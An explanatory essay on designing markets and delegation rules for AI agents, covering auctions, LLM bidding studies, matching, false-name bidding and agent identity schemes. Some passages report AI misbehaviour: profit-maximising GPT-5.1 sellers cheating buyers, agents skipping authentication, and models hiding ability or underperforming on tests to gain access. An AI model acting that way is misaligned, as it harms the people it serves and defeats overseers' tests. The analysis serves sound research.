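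In a market with many traders, giving up a little efficiency usually does the least harm. Suppose three buyers value identical bicycles at $300, $280 and $250, and three sellers have costs of $220, $230 and $245. A trade-reduction rule cancels the least valuable trade and uses that buyer's value and that seller's cost as prices, so the remaining buyers pay $250 and the remaining sellers receive $245. No trader can get a better price by lying, and the market loses only $5 of a possible $135 in gains from trade.

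### What faster and smarter agents cannot change

Both theorems already assume that participants reason perfectly, so more intelligence doesn't help. Speed doesn't help either, because even if two agents exchange a thousand offers a second for an hour, the whole exchange counts as one mechanism. That mechanism has an equivalent in which both agents report honestly, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to it, so in the standard example the agents can't get more than 84% of the possible gains from trade.

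Agents can still bring more buyers and sellers into the same market, which makes a cancelled trade matter less. They can also answer long lists of questions that would exhaust a person, and faster computers let a VCG auction handle more goods. A platform might try to remove the private information by reading both agents' instructions, but then Marta would have a reason to lie to her own agent by writing "$240" in its instructions.

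### Whether language models bid honestly

A dominant strategy helps only if agents play it, and people often don't. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares five models with human results reconstructed from published experiments. The table gives the average distance between actual and theoretically correct bids, as a percentage of the average correct bid. Bidders with private values each know what the item is worth to them. A common value is the same for everyone, but each bidder has only a rough estimate of it.

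| Auction | Humans | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, private values | 5.6% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| First-price, private values | 24.8% | 27.6% | 0.1% |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2% | 40.6% | 14.8% |
| First-price, common value | 47.6% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, bid almost perfectly when it knew what the item was worth to it. It did much worse in common-value auctions, where the item is worth the same to every bidder but none of them knows how much, so the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the most. That result comes from only 30 bids per auction format. Many real purchases have a common-value element, such as a used bicycle whose frame may have a hidden crack.

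Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) found in *Engineering Simplicity* that the older models usually made the mistake of bidding below their value in second-price auctions, whereas people tend to bid above it. The models' written plans often included keeping a profit margin, which makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid. GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of its value whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. It seems to have learned this habit from ordinary auctions and applied it under all three rules.

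Even small models can differ in how honestly they bid under the same rule. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), two Llama models bid under a strategy-proof rule, which makes honesty a dominant strategy. The item went to the right bidder in all 30 runs with each model, but the winning bid was exactly honest in all 30 runs with one model and in only one run with the other.

### Rules whose safety is obvious

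In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed obvious strategy-proofness, a stricter standard than strategy-proofness. A rule meets it if, at any point where a participant could first depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing.

A sealed second-price auction fails this test. For a bidder who values the item at $300, the worst result of bidding honestly is losing and gaining nothing. The best result of bidding $350 is winning against rivals who bid $10, for a gain of $290. The comparison is unfair because an honest bid would also have won against those rivals, but a bidder has to think through each case separately to see this.

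An ascending clock auction passes this test. The price rises in steps, each bidder decides whether to stay in or leave, and the last bidder remaining pays the price at which the second-to-last left. At $250, Marta gets nothing if she leaves and can't lose money by staying in until $300. Above $300, staying in can't gain her anything and could lose her money. According to *On the approximation guarantee of obviously strategyproof mechanisms* (2018), Li proved that the rules that pass this test are exactly those in which honesty is a dominant strategy even for bidders who can't reason case by case.

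The clock auction helped the older language models. Zhu and colleagues gave three bidders values between $0 and $49. Google's open model Gemma 3 bid $5.30 too little on average in the sealed auction but only $0.30 too little in the clock auction. GPT-4o's average error fell from $3.30 to $0.50, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell only from $1.60 to $1.20.

Changing the agents' instructions can achieve some of the gain without changing the auction. When Zhu and colleagues added a short statement that the bid determines whether you win and not what you pay, the average size of the error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Setting out the possible results of a bid lowered it to $1.29. But agents bid worse when they were asked to think about their opponents or told to be averse to risk, so a principal who tells an agent to "be careful" may make its bids worse.

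The agents' explanations were a poor guide to how well they bid. Bids improved after the short statement, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point. Another prompt made agents talk much more about worst cases without detectably improving their bids. Auditors should therefore examine an agent's bids before its explanations.

Rules that make the best strategy obvious probably matter less for stronger models, since Zhu and colleagues found that these models already bid close to their true values. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, GPT-5-mini stated the dominant strategy but never completed the clock auction's step-by-step procedure, so it produced no usable bids. The clock auction is also slow, because raising the price from $0 to $49 in 50-cent steps takes up to 98 decisions per bidder, while a sealed auction takes one.

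For a single item, a clock auction has no other drawback, since it still gives the item to the bidder who values it most. *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2023) examines how far this extends to auctions of several goods, where the answer is much less clear. On several allocation problems, a known family of clock-style rules performs quite poorly compared with ordinary strategy-proof rules.

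### First-price auctions among models

Markets often use first-price auctions, even though they don't reward honest bids, because the rules are simple and the winner doesn't have to trust the platform's report of the second-highest bid. But the bidder who values the item most can lose. Suppose one AI model would earn $1.00 from answering a request but bids $0.50 because its rivals usually bid less. If a rival that would earn $0.60 bids $0.55, the rival wins and the request produces $0.40 less value.

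Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, studied how bad this can get when models bid to answer users' prompts. In equilibrium, the auction always achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible welfare, or about 63%. If the bidders' values are independent, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e², or 86.5%. Close competition helps as well. If the second-highest value is always at least a fraction α of the average highest value, the guaranteed share is

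1 − 1/e + α/e

A runner-up that is always at least half as good as the average best model therefore raises the guarantee to about 82%.

Real competition is less reliable than that. If two models reach 90% of the average best value nine times out of ten, the guarantee is only about 63%. It rises to 74% with four such models and 84% with sixteen. These are worst cases, and Trivedi and colleagues found that losses in simulated markets were often much smaller. A platform can also enter its own model to keep the others from bidding too low.

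The guarantees apply only if agents play the equilibrium. Judging by the table above, GPT-5-mini comes close when it knows its value, but GPT-4o doesn't. Even a guarantee of 100% wouldn't mean that users got a good deal, because welfare here includes the platform's revenue and the analysis assumes that users pay exactly what an answer is worth to them.

### Matching without prices

Places at schools and nurseries are usually assigned without an auction, and AI agents could apply for them on people's behalf. The best-known method is deferred acceptance. Each applicant applies to its first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. This repeats until there are no more rejections. Applicants can safely rank schools honestly because a rejection never harms their chances at the next school. The result is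 also stable, meaning that no applicant and school would both prefer each other to what they got.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared five such rules with free negotiation. Five agents on each side had to pair up as job seekers and companies, students and high schools, or parents and nurseries. The researchers used GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning switched off and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran 100 trials of each setting. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which made profitable lying as easy as possible.

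Deferred acceptance produced a stable result in at least 86% of trials in every setting, and in most settings it did so more often than negotiation. Agents that negotiated with randomly assigned partners for up to 30 rounds reached a stable result in only 60% of trials, even in their best setting. Agents that chose their own negotiating partners did better, reaching 99% or 100% in three settings, but their success depended heavily on the preferences involved.

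Agents were also more honest than people under deferred acceptance. In settings that matched an earlier experiment with human subjects, 95% of agents ranked their options honestly, compared with about 55% of people. Under the Boston mechanism, which makes each acceptance final and so penalizes an unsuccessful first choice, agents often lied and often gained from it. Capable agents may therefore exploit a flawed rule more thoroughly than people do.

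Agents weren't always honest under strategy-proof rules, though. In top trading cycles, applicants swap their priorities at different schools in closed loops, and an honest ranking is again a dominant strategy. Gemini was honest only about 70% to 90% of the time under this rule, less often than under a variant of deferred acceptance that isn't strategy-proof. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the procedure may have been too complicated for the agents to follow. Agents were also less honest when the same problem was worded as a job market than when it was worded as school or nursery admissions.

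Agents sometimes named the rules and their dominant strategies in their reasoning, although the prompts mentioned neither. They had presumably learned about both in training. A platform that invents its own rule can't count on agents already knowing it, so it would benefit from publishing a clear explanation of why honesty is safe.

### Incentives hidden in markups

In auctions and matching, an agent can work out a good choice from the rule and its own preferences. Repairs are harder, because the buyer also has to predict what the seller will do. If a mechanic tells Marta that her bicycle needs a new gearbox, she may never find out whether a small adjustment would have been enough. Economists call such services credence goods.

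In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) built markets in which four sellers and four buyers all used GPT-5.1. Each buyer had a small or a large problem with equal probability, and only the seller could tell which. A solution was worth $10 to the buyer. The minor repair cost the seller $2 and solved only small problems, while the major repair cost $6 and solved either kind. A buyer who stayed out of the market received $1.60.

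In one version, buyers could see which repair they got, so sellers had to charge the price for that repair. The seller's incentives then depend on its markups. At prices of $5 for a minor repair and $9 for a major one, the seller earns $3 on either and has no reason to cheat. The average buyer makes $3. At prices of $4 and $7, the seller earns $2 on the minor repair and $1 on the major one, so it will always choose the minor one. Half the buyers would still have their problem, and the average buyer would make only $1, less than by staying out of the market.

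Two groups of sellers set these prices on average, and the buyers responded wrongly to both. All of them bought at $4 and $7, and none bought at $5 and $9. GPT-5.1 had answered every comprehension question about the rules correctly, so the errors evidently came from responding to the price level and ignoring the markups, not from misunderstanding the game.

Sellers with no instruction to be fair continued to cheat almost every time over 16 rounds, even though competition drove prices down and most buyers came back. In an earlier experiment with human subjects, making the repair visible raised the share of possible gains achieved from 13% to 34%. With GPT-5.1 under its default instructions, the share fell from 47% to 9%. Letting buyers recognise individual sellers raised buyers' total earnings from $103 to $184 with default sellers, but lowered them from $160 to $55 when the sellers had instructions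 to maximise their own profit.

Two changes did work. The first was instructing sellers to care about fairness or about total gains. These sellers rarely left a problem unsolved, although those maximising total gains often lost money. This is hard to rely on because a buyer normally can't check what instructions a seller's agent has. The second was making sellers liable for solving the problem. Every buyer then took part, even in a single round. Buyers got what they needed, but many sellers still charged for the major repair after doing the minor one.

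## One principal behind many agents: false identities and how to prevent them

Making sellers liable for bad repairs works only if a seller can't close its account and open another. Auctions are open to a similar trick, false-name bidding, in which one bidder poses as several. People have long been able to do this with a second email address, but agents make it much easier on a large scale. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) lists perfect replication and instant creation among the traits that distinguish agents from human traders. A firm can copy an agent's code, knowledge and strategy without loss and start as many copies as it likes. Someone posing as fifty buyers used to have to keep up fifty correspondences, but now the copies can do that, and the main expense is computing time.

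On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or almost 90 agents per person, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). False identities, which computer scientists call Sybils, can distort anything that depends on a head count, such as votes, average ratings and one-per-customer limits.

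False identities can also distort official statistics. Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A seller with the whole market scores 10,000, but if it trades under ten names with equal shares, the index falls to 1,000. Splitting can also make wealth look less equal. If two traders hold $10 each and one divides its money into accounts of $9 and $1, the Gini coefficient rises. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) proved that a measure of inequality is unaffected by false identities only if it depends on total wealth alone, which means it can't show how people share that wealth.

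### How two names beat an honest bid

Suppose a platform sells two goods, A and B, using VCG payments, where each winner pays for the loss it causes the other bidders. One bidder offers $8 for the pair and nothing for either good alone. A second bidder values the pair at $7, so it loses if it bids honestly.

Instead, it enters two agents under different names. One bids $8 for A and the other bids $8 for B. These bids total $16, so the agents win. Without the first agent, the best total for the others would be $8, either from the rival taking the pair or from the second agent taking B. With the first agent present, the others still get $8, from the second agent's win. The first agent therefore doesn't seem to reduce the others' total, so it pays nothing, and the same is true of the second. The bidder gets both goods for free, the seller earns nothing, and the rival goes without goods that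 it values more.

The trick is risky because both agents bid more than the goods are worth to their principal. If two other buyers had each bid $5 for one of the goods, the principal would have paid $10 for a pair worth $7. The principal therefore needs some idea of the competing bids, which an agent could get by taking part in similar auctions many times a day.

A bidder can sometimes save money by splitting into several identities, even if none of them exaggerates its bid. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example in which a bidder values each of two goods at $7 and a rival bids $12 for the pair. Under one name, the bidder pays $12 for both goods. Under two names, each bidding $7 for one good, it pays $5 per good, or $10 in total.

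### The price of false-name-proofness

An auction is false-name-proof if each bidder does best by reporting its true type under a single name, however many names it could use. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no false-name-proof auction for several goods can always give the goods to the bidders who value them most.

To illustrate the proof, suppose the rival again bids $8 for the pair, while two separate bidders each want one good and value it at $7. An efficient auction gives the goods to these two bidders because their combined value of $14 exceeds $8. Each would still have won with any bid above $1, since adding the other's $7 would bring the total above $8. So for honest bidding to be the best strategy, neither can pay more than about $1.

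Now replace these two with one bidder who values each good at $7. This bidder could imitate them by using two names. To remove any reason to do so, an auction must charge the bidder no more than about $2 for both goods. But then a bidder who values each good at only $3 could claim to value each at $7 and get both for about $2. The rival would lose, although the pair is worth $8 to it and only $6 to the winner.

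VCG remains safe from false identities if the goods are substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one good never makes a bidder stop wanting another. Identical items meet this condition when each extra item is worth no more to a bidder than the last, provided that every bid fits this pattern. The problem arises with buyers who need a whole package, like the rival.

When such buyers are present, a false-name-proof auction for m goods can guarantee at most 2/(m+1) of the best possible value, under a minor technical condition, according to *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012). That is two-thirds for two goods and a fifth for nine. If bidders can also withdraw some of their false bids, the limit falls to 1/m, which an auction can reach by selling everything as one bundle. These are worst cases, and an auction may do much better most of the time.

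### Large exchanges and limited budgets

False identities can remain profitable in a large market, even when each identity has little influence. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (Nag, 2025) studies an exchange where participants trade bundles of goods at prices that roughly balance supply and demand. One identity's gain from lying shrinks toward zero as the number of identities grows. Nag proved that a principal's gain also shrinks toward zero only if the largest principal's share of identities does. A principal that keeps 10% of the identities by adding copies as the market grows can continue to profit from manipulation. The result assumes that prices respond smoothly to small changes in who takes part, which Nag accepts will sometimes be false.

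A more encouraging result concerns adaptive clinching auctions, which sell a divisible good, such as computing time, to bidders with limited budgets. As the price rises, a bidder secures part of the supply once the others' remaining demand can't cover it all. In *Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that a bidder never benefits from splitting into several identities, whatever values those identities report, as long as their declared budgets add up to no more than the bidder's real budget. For example, a bidder with $100 gains nothing by posing as ten bidders with $10 each.

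The platform can enforce the condition by making every identity deposit its budget beforehand. On a blockchain, a trader might try to borrow the deposit and repay it within a single transaction, so the platform should take deposits in one block and settle the auction in a later one. The same paper also studies automated market makers, which are pools of assets that trade at prices set by a formula. It proves that if traders can overstate their budgets in these markets, no deterministic rule can both reward honesty and meet even a relaxed standard of efficiency.

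### Fees and deposits

If bidders can still gain from false names under the auction rule, the platform can charge a fee or require a deposit for each name. In the first VCG example, two names earn our bidder $7, so a fee of more than $3.50 per name would make the trick unprofitable. It would also keep out every honest bidder who expects to gain less than $3.50. A refundable deposit is easier on honest participants, but it deters cheating only if the platform can detect false names and keep the money. Fees and deposits are good for privacy because they reveal little about who is paying, but they favor the rich.

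Nag's analysis gives a sense of how large the fee has to be. In slightly simplified form, a fee per identity deters false names in a large exchange with n identities if it is at least

K/√n + c/n

The first term covers what one identity can gain by lying, and the second covers its share of the principal's effect on prices. A market 100 times larger therefore needs at most about a tenth of the fee. But K and c depend on how strongly prices and participants' gains react, which a platform may not know.

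Some existing charges are too low to deter anyone. ERC-8004 is an open standard for registering and rating agents on blockchains, in use since January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that nearly half of the agents on the standard's Ethereum registry in the first few months arrived in batches of up to 182. The median cost of submitting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the two other blockchains they studied.

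### One credential per person

A platform can instead give each person one credential and let them enter an auction only once. Proof-of-personhood systems aim to guarantee one account per person. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that it is unclear what "one" means for an agent, which could be unique in its model, its operator or its abilities. An auction should probably count operators, since two different models working for Marta could split her bid just as well as two copies of one model.

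Such credentials would stop one person from opening a thousand accounts alone. But the system has to check whether each newcomer has already enrolled, typically with biometric data or a government document, which shuts out people who can't or won't provide them. A company with 500 employees might still enter 500 times.

People can also rent out their credentials. A second name is worth up to $7 to our bidder, so it could offer to pay a stranger $1 for the use of their credential, which would be genuine and pass every check. A stolen credential would pass too, and *AI Identity* (2026) notes that others can steal or share the credentials an agent carries. Checks can also fail because agents don't insist on them. *Toward Web 4.0* cites an experiment in which language-model agents occasionally agreed to skip authentication.

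### Registering agents to a legal owner

Registration lets a principal have many agents but records who is responsible for each. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that identifying who is responsible is the only form of accountability with legal force, because monitoring, bad ratings and preventive controls don't give a victim anyone to sue. A claim must link the harmful action to the agent and the agent to its principal.

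Leading identity companies provide the second link by registering every agent to a verified person or organisation and keeping an audit trail. These records can expose small businesses and individuals to platforms that exploit what they learn. The European Union's digital identity wallet lets users decide which details to reveal in each interaction.

China has built a national system in which no business learns who the principal is. The Ministry of Public Security knows each verified person but not which agents are theirs, while the State Information Center can link each agent to a pseudonym but not to a person. A legal authority can identify the principal only by compelling both agencies. He et al., two of whom work for bodies that help run the system, acknowledge that this separation is institutional and that no cryptography prevents a state with power over both agencies from combining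 their records.

Registration can still lead to the wrong person, because a straw principal, who lends their name to someone else's agent, is a real legal person but not the one responsible. Tracing owners after a fraud also doesn't protect an auction, because the platform has to know whether two bidders share an owner before it sets the payments. If the platform can't see who the owners are, it needs someone who can to tell it whether the bidders share one.

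### Reputation that is costly to abandon

Ratings give a seller a reason to keep its identity, provided that a new one is worth less. In Karten, Crow and Jin's *Agent Bazaar* (2026), twelve AI sellers offered used cars to twelve AI buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest principal controlled up to nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones. A poor car was worth $5,000 to a buyer, while the asking price for a mint-condition car was at least $42,500. Whenever an identity's share of positive ratings fell below 30%, the principal replaced that identity with a new one that started at 80%.

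With three false identities, the dishonest principal took less than 5% of sales revenue. With nine, it took 10% to 17%, depending on the buyers' model. That is well below its 75% share of the sellers, so the buyers were avoiding many of the bad offers. But they also became more reluctant to buy from anyone, and bids fell from about ten per round to six. Honest sellers kept near-perfect ratings while the false identities' ratings fell to 40% or 50%, but the buyers didn't use this difference systematically. In one setting with six false identities, telling buyers to check each listing's price against its description and the seller's rating cut the dishonest principal's share of revenue by about 30%.

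The starting rating of 80% is a weakness because it made a new name better than one with a lower rating. Starting newcomers near the bottom would remove the gain from starting again under a new name. But it would also make honest newcomers sell cheaply until they had built up a record, and a long record under one name lets others follow everything its owner does. A good name that is expensive to build is also worth buying, and the owner of an ERC-8004 identity can sell it along with its history because it is a transferable token.

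People who can easily create new identities can also fake ratings. ERC-8004 bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from a second wallet. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as likely participants in coordinated campaigns. The evidence is circumstantial, such as wallets that got their first funds from the same source. A single extreme rating could also distort an agent's score, because the registry sets almost no limit on a rating's value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have lowered its average to zero.

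*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system in which the number of identities doesn't matter. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, in dollars, to agents it knows, and a payment can go through only along a chain with enough unused trust. Suppose honest agents extend $20 of trust in total to a fraudster. The fraudster can create 10,000 identities that all vouch for one another, but every payment they receive from honest agents has to draw on the same $20. A good review frees the trust for another payment, and a bad review uses it up.

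The system limits losses but doesn't prevent them, so honest agents can still lose the $20. It also depends on a set of honest founding members, and new sellers have to pay one of them to get started. In tests, approving a typical payment cost 4 to 21 cents, which is reasonable for buying a bicycle but too much for an agent that makes thousands of tiny payments.

### Identity schemes in late 2026

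An identity scheme can establish which agent is acting, on whose behalf, or what it is allowed to do. *SoulAuth* (2026) stresses that these are separate questions, and according to *Provable Authority* (2026), the industry's payment protocols differ in which ones they address. The table compares these protocols with the registries and China's schemes.

| Scheme | What it establishes | Principal or software? |
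|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | Which blockchain wallet holds the agent's token | Software, plus a wallet whose owner may be unknown |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Which agent a merchant is dealing with | Software |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | That a user signed an authorisation for the transaction | The principal's consent |
| Identity companies' agent registries | Which person or organisation sponsors the agent | Principal |
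| China's agent identity codes | A unique, traceable code for each agent | Software, as far as the announcement goes |
| China's national identity layer | That a verified legal principal stands behind the agent | Principal, but only legal authorities can learn who |

The protocol from OpenAI and Stripe standardises checkout but largely leaves identity to others. Identities are easiest to count in open registries. Blockchain-based markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October, according to Zhang, Luo and Kate. But in May, Xiong and colleagues found that only 3% to 15% of ERC-8004 registrations, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file listing at least one service, so most of these identities were probably placeholders.

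China issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents in key industries when it released its national standards in July, Lin and Zhang (2026) report in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection*. The separate national identity layer was to launch publicly in the third quarter. The country's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for more standards on agent identifiers but doesn't yet specify how to authenticate agents or establish their authority to act for someone, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*.

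*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes how company platforms elsewhere increasingly issue identifiers in their own formats. If a firm runs agents on two platforms, a seller may be unable to tell that the agents share an owner. The US standards agency, NIST, has begun work on agent identity and authorisation. Long chains of delegation remain an unsolved problem in every country. If Marta's agent hires a second agent to compare prices, and the second hires a third to arrange delivery, no standard now in use lets the delivery company verify the whole chain back to Marta.

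## Setting rewards and permissions when an agent's aims and abilities are unknown

Even if a delivery company could trace a chain of agents back to Marta, she wouldn't know whether each one was acting in her interest. An agent may have picked up aims of its own in training, or its supplier may earn more when it spends more. She may also not know what it can do. In an auction, agents only send reports and the platform decides the outcome. An agent that buys or negotiates also acts, so someone has to decide what it is allowed to do and how to reward it for doing that well.

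### When a limit beats both trust and prohibition

Economists often trace the theory of delegation to Bengt Holmström's 1977 PhD thesis, according to *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018). In the basic problem, a principal relies on a better-informed agent with different aims and can't use payments to align their aims. The principal can only choose which actions to allow.

Suppose the bicycle shop lets an agent decide how much to spend on spare parts each month. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and only the agent knows it. The agent prefers to spend $200 more than the right amount, perhaps because its supplier earns a commission. If $1,000 counts as 1, the right amount is uniform on [0,1] and the agent's bias, b, is 0.2. The shop's loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in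 *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, call this set-up Holmström's benchmark.

| Policy | What the agent spends | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | $200 too much every month | 0.040 |
| Fixed amount | $500 every month | 0.083 |
| Cap at $800 | $200 too much, but never more than $800 | 0.029 |

Full discretion gives a loss of 0.2² = 0.04 every month. The fixed amount gives an average loss of 1/12, the average squared distance between 1/2 and a random point between 0 and 1. Under the cap, the agent still overspends by $200 when the right amount is below $600, which happens 60% of the time. This adds 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 to the average loss. When the right amount is above $600, the agent spends $800, and the error ranges from $200 too much to $200 too little. The average squared error in those months is 0.0133, which adds 0.4 × 0.0133 = 0.005.

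The best cap equals the average right amount over the months in which it binds. An $800 cap binds when the right amount is between $600 and $1,000, a range that averages $800. In general the best cap is 1 − b, so a more biased agent gets a lower cap. At b = 1/2 the agent has no discretion, and the shop fixes its spending at $500. Anesi and Seidmann credit Melumad and Shibano's *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (1991) with showing that no other mechanism is better for the principal than the best set of permitted actions. The shop would therefore do no better by asking the agent for the right amount and then setting the spending itself.

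A simple cap is not always the best limit on what an agent may spend. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that allowing an unbroken range of actions is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned, but may not be otherwise. The best limit also depends on how the right amount varies. If $400 is right in quiet months and $900 in busy ones, and the agent prefers to spend $100 more than the right amount, the shop can allow only those two amounts. In a quiet month the agent would rather spend $400 than $900, so it always spends the right amount. Every cap does worse, because one high enough for busy months lets the agent spend $500 in quiet ones. This example comes from *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026), which also considers a principal who knows only the average right amount. The best protection against the worst case is then to draw the cap at random and announce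 it before the agent acts. Any fixed cap works badly for some pattern of months, but no single pattern is as bad for all the caps the shop might draw.

*Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) shows that linking several decisions can preserve some discretion even for an agent whose bias exceeds 1/2. Suppose the shop needs tyres and brakes, the right amounts to spend on them are independent and between $0 and $1,000 each, and the agent wants to overspend equally on both. If the agent has to divide exactly $1,000 between them, the two biases cancel out, and it spends more on whichever part the shop needs more. The total loss is 1/12 however biased the agent is, half the loss from fixing each amount at $500.

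### Hidden aims and hidden abilities

In Holmström's model, the principal knows the agent's bias. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) drops that assumption. In its framework, an agent's type includes its preferences, the actions it can take and the information it has. These preferences can simply be a compact description of consistent choices, and the software need not want anything in a human sense.

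The designer first receives a report from the agent and then sets a reward for each action. The report can be anything the designer can learn beforehand, such as a test score, an interview or the record of a trial period. A prohibition is treated as a reward of minus infinity, so the same framework covers permissions.

Bergemann and colleagues assume that agents can hide ability but can't fake it. An agent that can manage a $1,000 order can deliberately fail a test that requires it, but an agent that can't manage one won't pass. A high score therefore proves ability, while a low score could mean that the agent lacks the ability or is hiding it. There is no such evidence for aims, since a biased agent can claim to be unbiased.

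With this asymmetry, a version of the revelation principle still holds, so the designer only needs to consider systems in which the agent reports its type honestly and then follows a recommended plan. The usual proof still works provided that an agent able to pass for another can also send every message the other could. Agents meet this condition if they can only withhold evidence.

Because the agent chooses its own actions, the rules have to deter it both from misreporting its type and from misreporting and then ignoring the recommendation that follows.

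### When testing screens out bias

Suppose the shop's agent is equally likely to be a weaker version, which can manage orders of up to $900, or a stronger one, which can manage $1,000. The stronger version overspends by $100 and the weaker by $300, so the best cap is $900 for the stronger version and $700 for the weaker. The shop sets a test that only the stronger version can pass and gives the higher cap to an agent that passes. The stronger version has no reason to fail on purpose, because failing would lower its cap. The shop therefore does as well as if it had known which version it had, with an average loss of 0.031.

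Now swap the biases. The best cap is $900 for the weaker version and $700 for the stronger one, but if the shop used those caps, the stronger version would gain by failing the test. To prevent this, the cap after a pass has to be at least as high as the cap after a fail. The best the shop can do is to give both versions the same cap and ignore the score. That cap depends on the average squared bias:

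1 − √((0.1² + 0.3²)/2) = 0.776, or $776

Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of abilities. Testing works as well as full knowledge when more capable agents are less biased, but it doesn't help when they are more biased. In this small example, the shop's average loss rises only from 0.031 to 0.033 when testing doesn't help.

Nobody has established which case describes shopping agents. Sellers would presumably pay most to influence the agents that people trust with their largest purchases, which suggests bias could rise with ability. The leading AI companies already tie the conditions for releasing a model to its measured abilities. Bergemann and colleagues point out that if a lower score brings more access, such a policy gives a more capable model an incentive to underperform.

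Uncertainty about the agent's aims is also enough to lower the best cap. If the agent's bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the average is still 0.2, but the best cap falls from $800 to $717 and the loss rises from 0.029 to 0.044. Research that reveals an agent's aims is therefore valuable even if it doesn't improve them. When the average bias exceeds a third, however, a little more uncertainty lowers the loss, because the cap limits the more biased versions of the agent while the less biased ones use their discretion well.

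Greater expertise can also hurt the principal. Anesi and Seidmann found that for intermediate levels of bias, the principal can do better with a less expert agent that can't tell certain situations apart.

### Scoring agents against each other

A designer that can't check an agent's report against the truth may be able to check it against another agent's report. Suppose two agents examine photographs of a used bicycle for a buyer. Half the time the frame is sound and neither agent finds a crack. The rest of the time the frame is cracked and exactly one of them finds the crack. Both agents want the buyer to buy the bicycle.

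What an agent has seen affects what it should expect of the other. An agent that found a crack knows that the other found nothing. One that found nothing should think the other found nothing either with probability 2/3. The buyer can therefore treat each report as a prediction about the other report and score it with

2p − Σq²

where p is the probability that the prediction gave to the other agent's actual report, and Σq² is the sum of the squares of all the predicted probabilities.

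| An agent's report | Other agent reports no crack | Other agent reports a crack |
|---|---|---|
| No crack | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Crack | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that found a crack scores 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for concealing it. An agent that found nothing expects 5/9 for honesty and 1/3 for inventing a crack. Honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases. If a false report could otherwise gain an agent up to $50, the buyer has to multiply the scores by at least 50 ÷ (2/9) = 225. The full scheme of Bergemann and colleagues also cancels each agent's own stake in the purchase and prohibits any action other than the recommended one. With finitely many types, it can bring about any feasible outcome if different types always have different expectations about the other agents.

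However, there are other equilibria besides honesty. If one agent always reports a crack and the other never does, neither can raise its score by changing its report alone, and the buyer learns nothing. Bergemann and colleagues prove only that the desired outcome is an equilibrium, and they leave collusion to later work. But they cite encouraging experiments by Qiu and colleagues, in which training on peer scores recovered most of the accuracy that language models had lost when they were trained to deceive.

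Penalties can also fail to deter small lies. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, points out that when types vary continuously, the gain from a small lie can shrink in proportion to its size while the penalty shrinks with its square. If overstating a repair cost by x dollars gains an agent x dollars but brings a scoring penalty of x²/10 dollars, any overstatement under $10 is profitable, and $5 is the most profitable. If the penalty is ten times as large, overstatements under $1 are still profitable.

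### Rewards that depend on two agents' choices

Coupled rewards make what one agent earns depend on what another does. Say two agents each buy parts for a different branch of the shop, and the same amount is right for both branches. One agent wants to spend $200 too much and the other $200 too little. The shop knows that the biases are equal and opposite, but not how large they are or which agent wants to overspend. It deducts 4.5 times the squared difference between the two agents' spending from each agent's reward.

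If the first agent overspends by e and the second underspends by e′, the first agent wants to minimise

(e − 0.2)² + 4.5(e + e′)²

The second agent faces the same problem in the opposite direction. In equilibrium both errors are 0.02, so when $500 is right, the agents spend $520 and $480 instead of $700 and $300. The shop's total loss falls from 0.08 to 0.0008, and a larger deduction would bring it closer to zero. Bergemann and colleagues give more complicated rewards for biases that aren't equal and opposite. The size of the disagreement then reveals both biases, and the rewards correct them.

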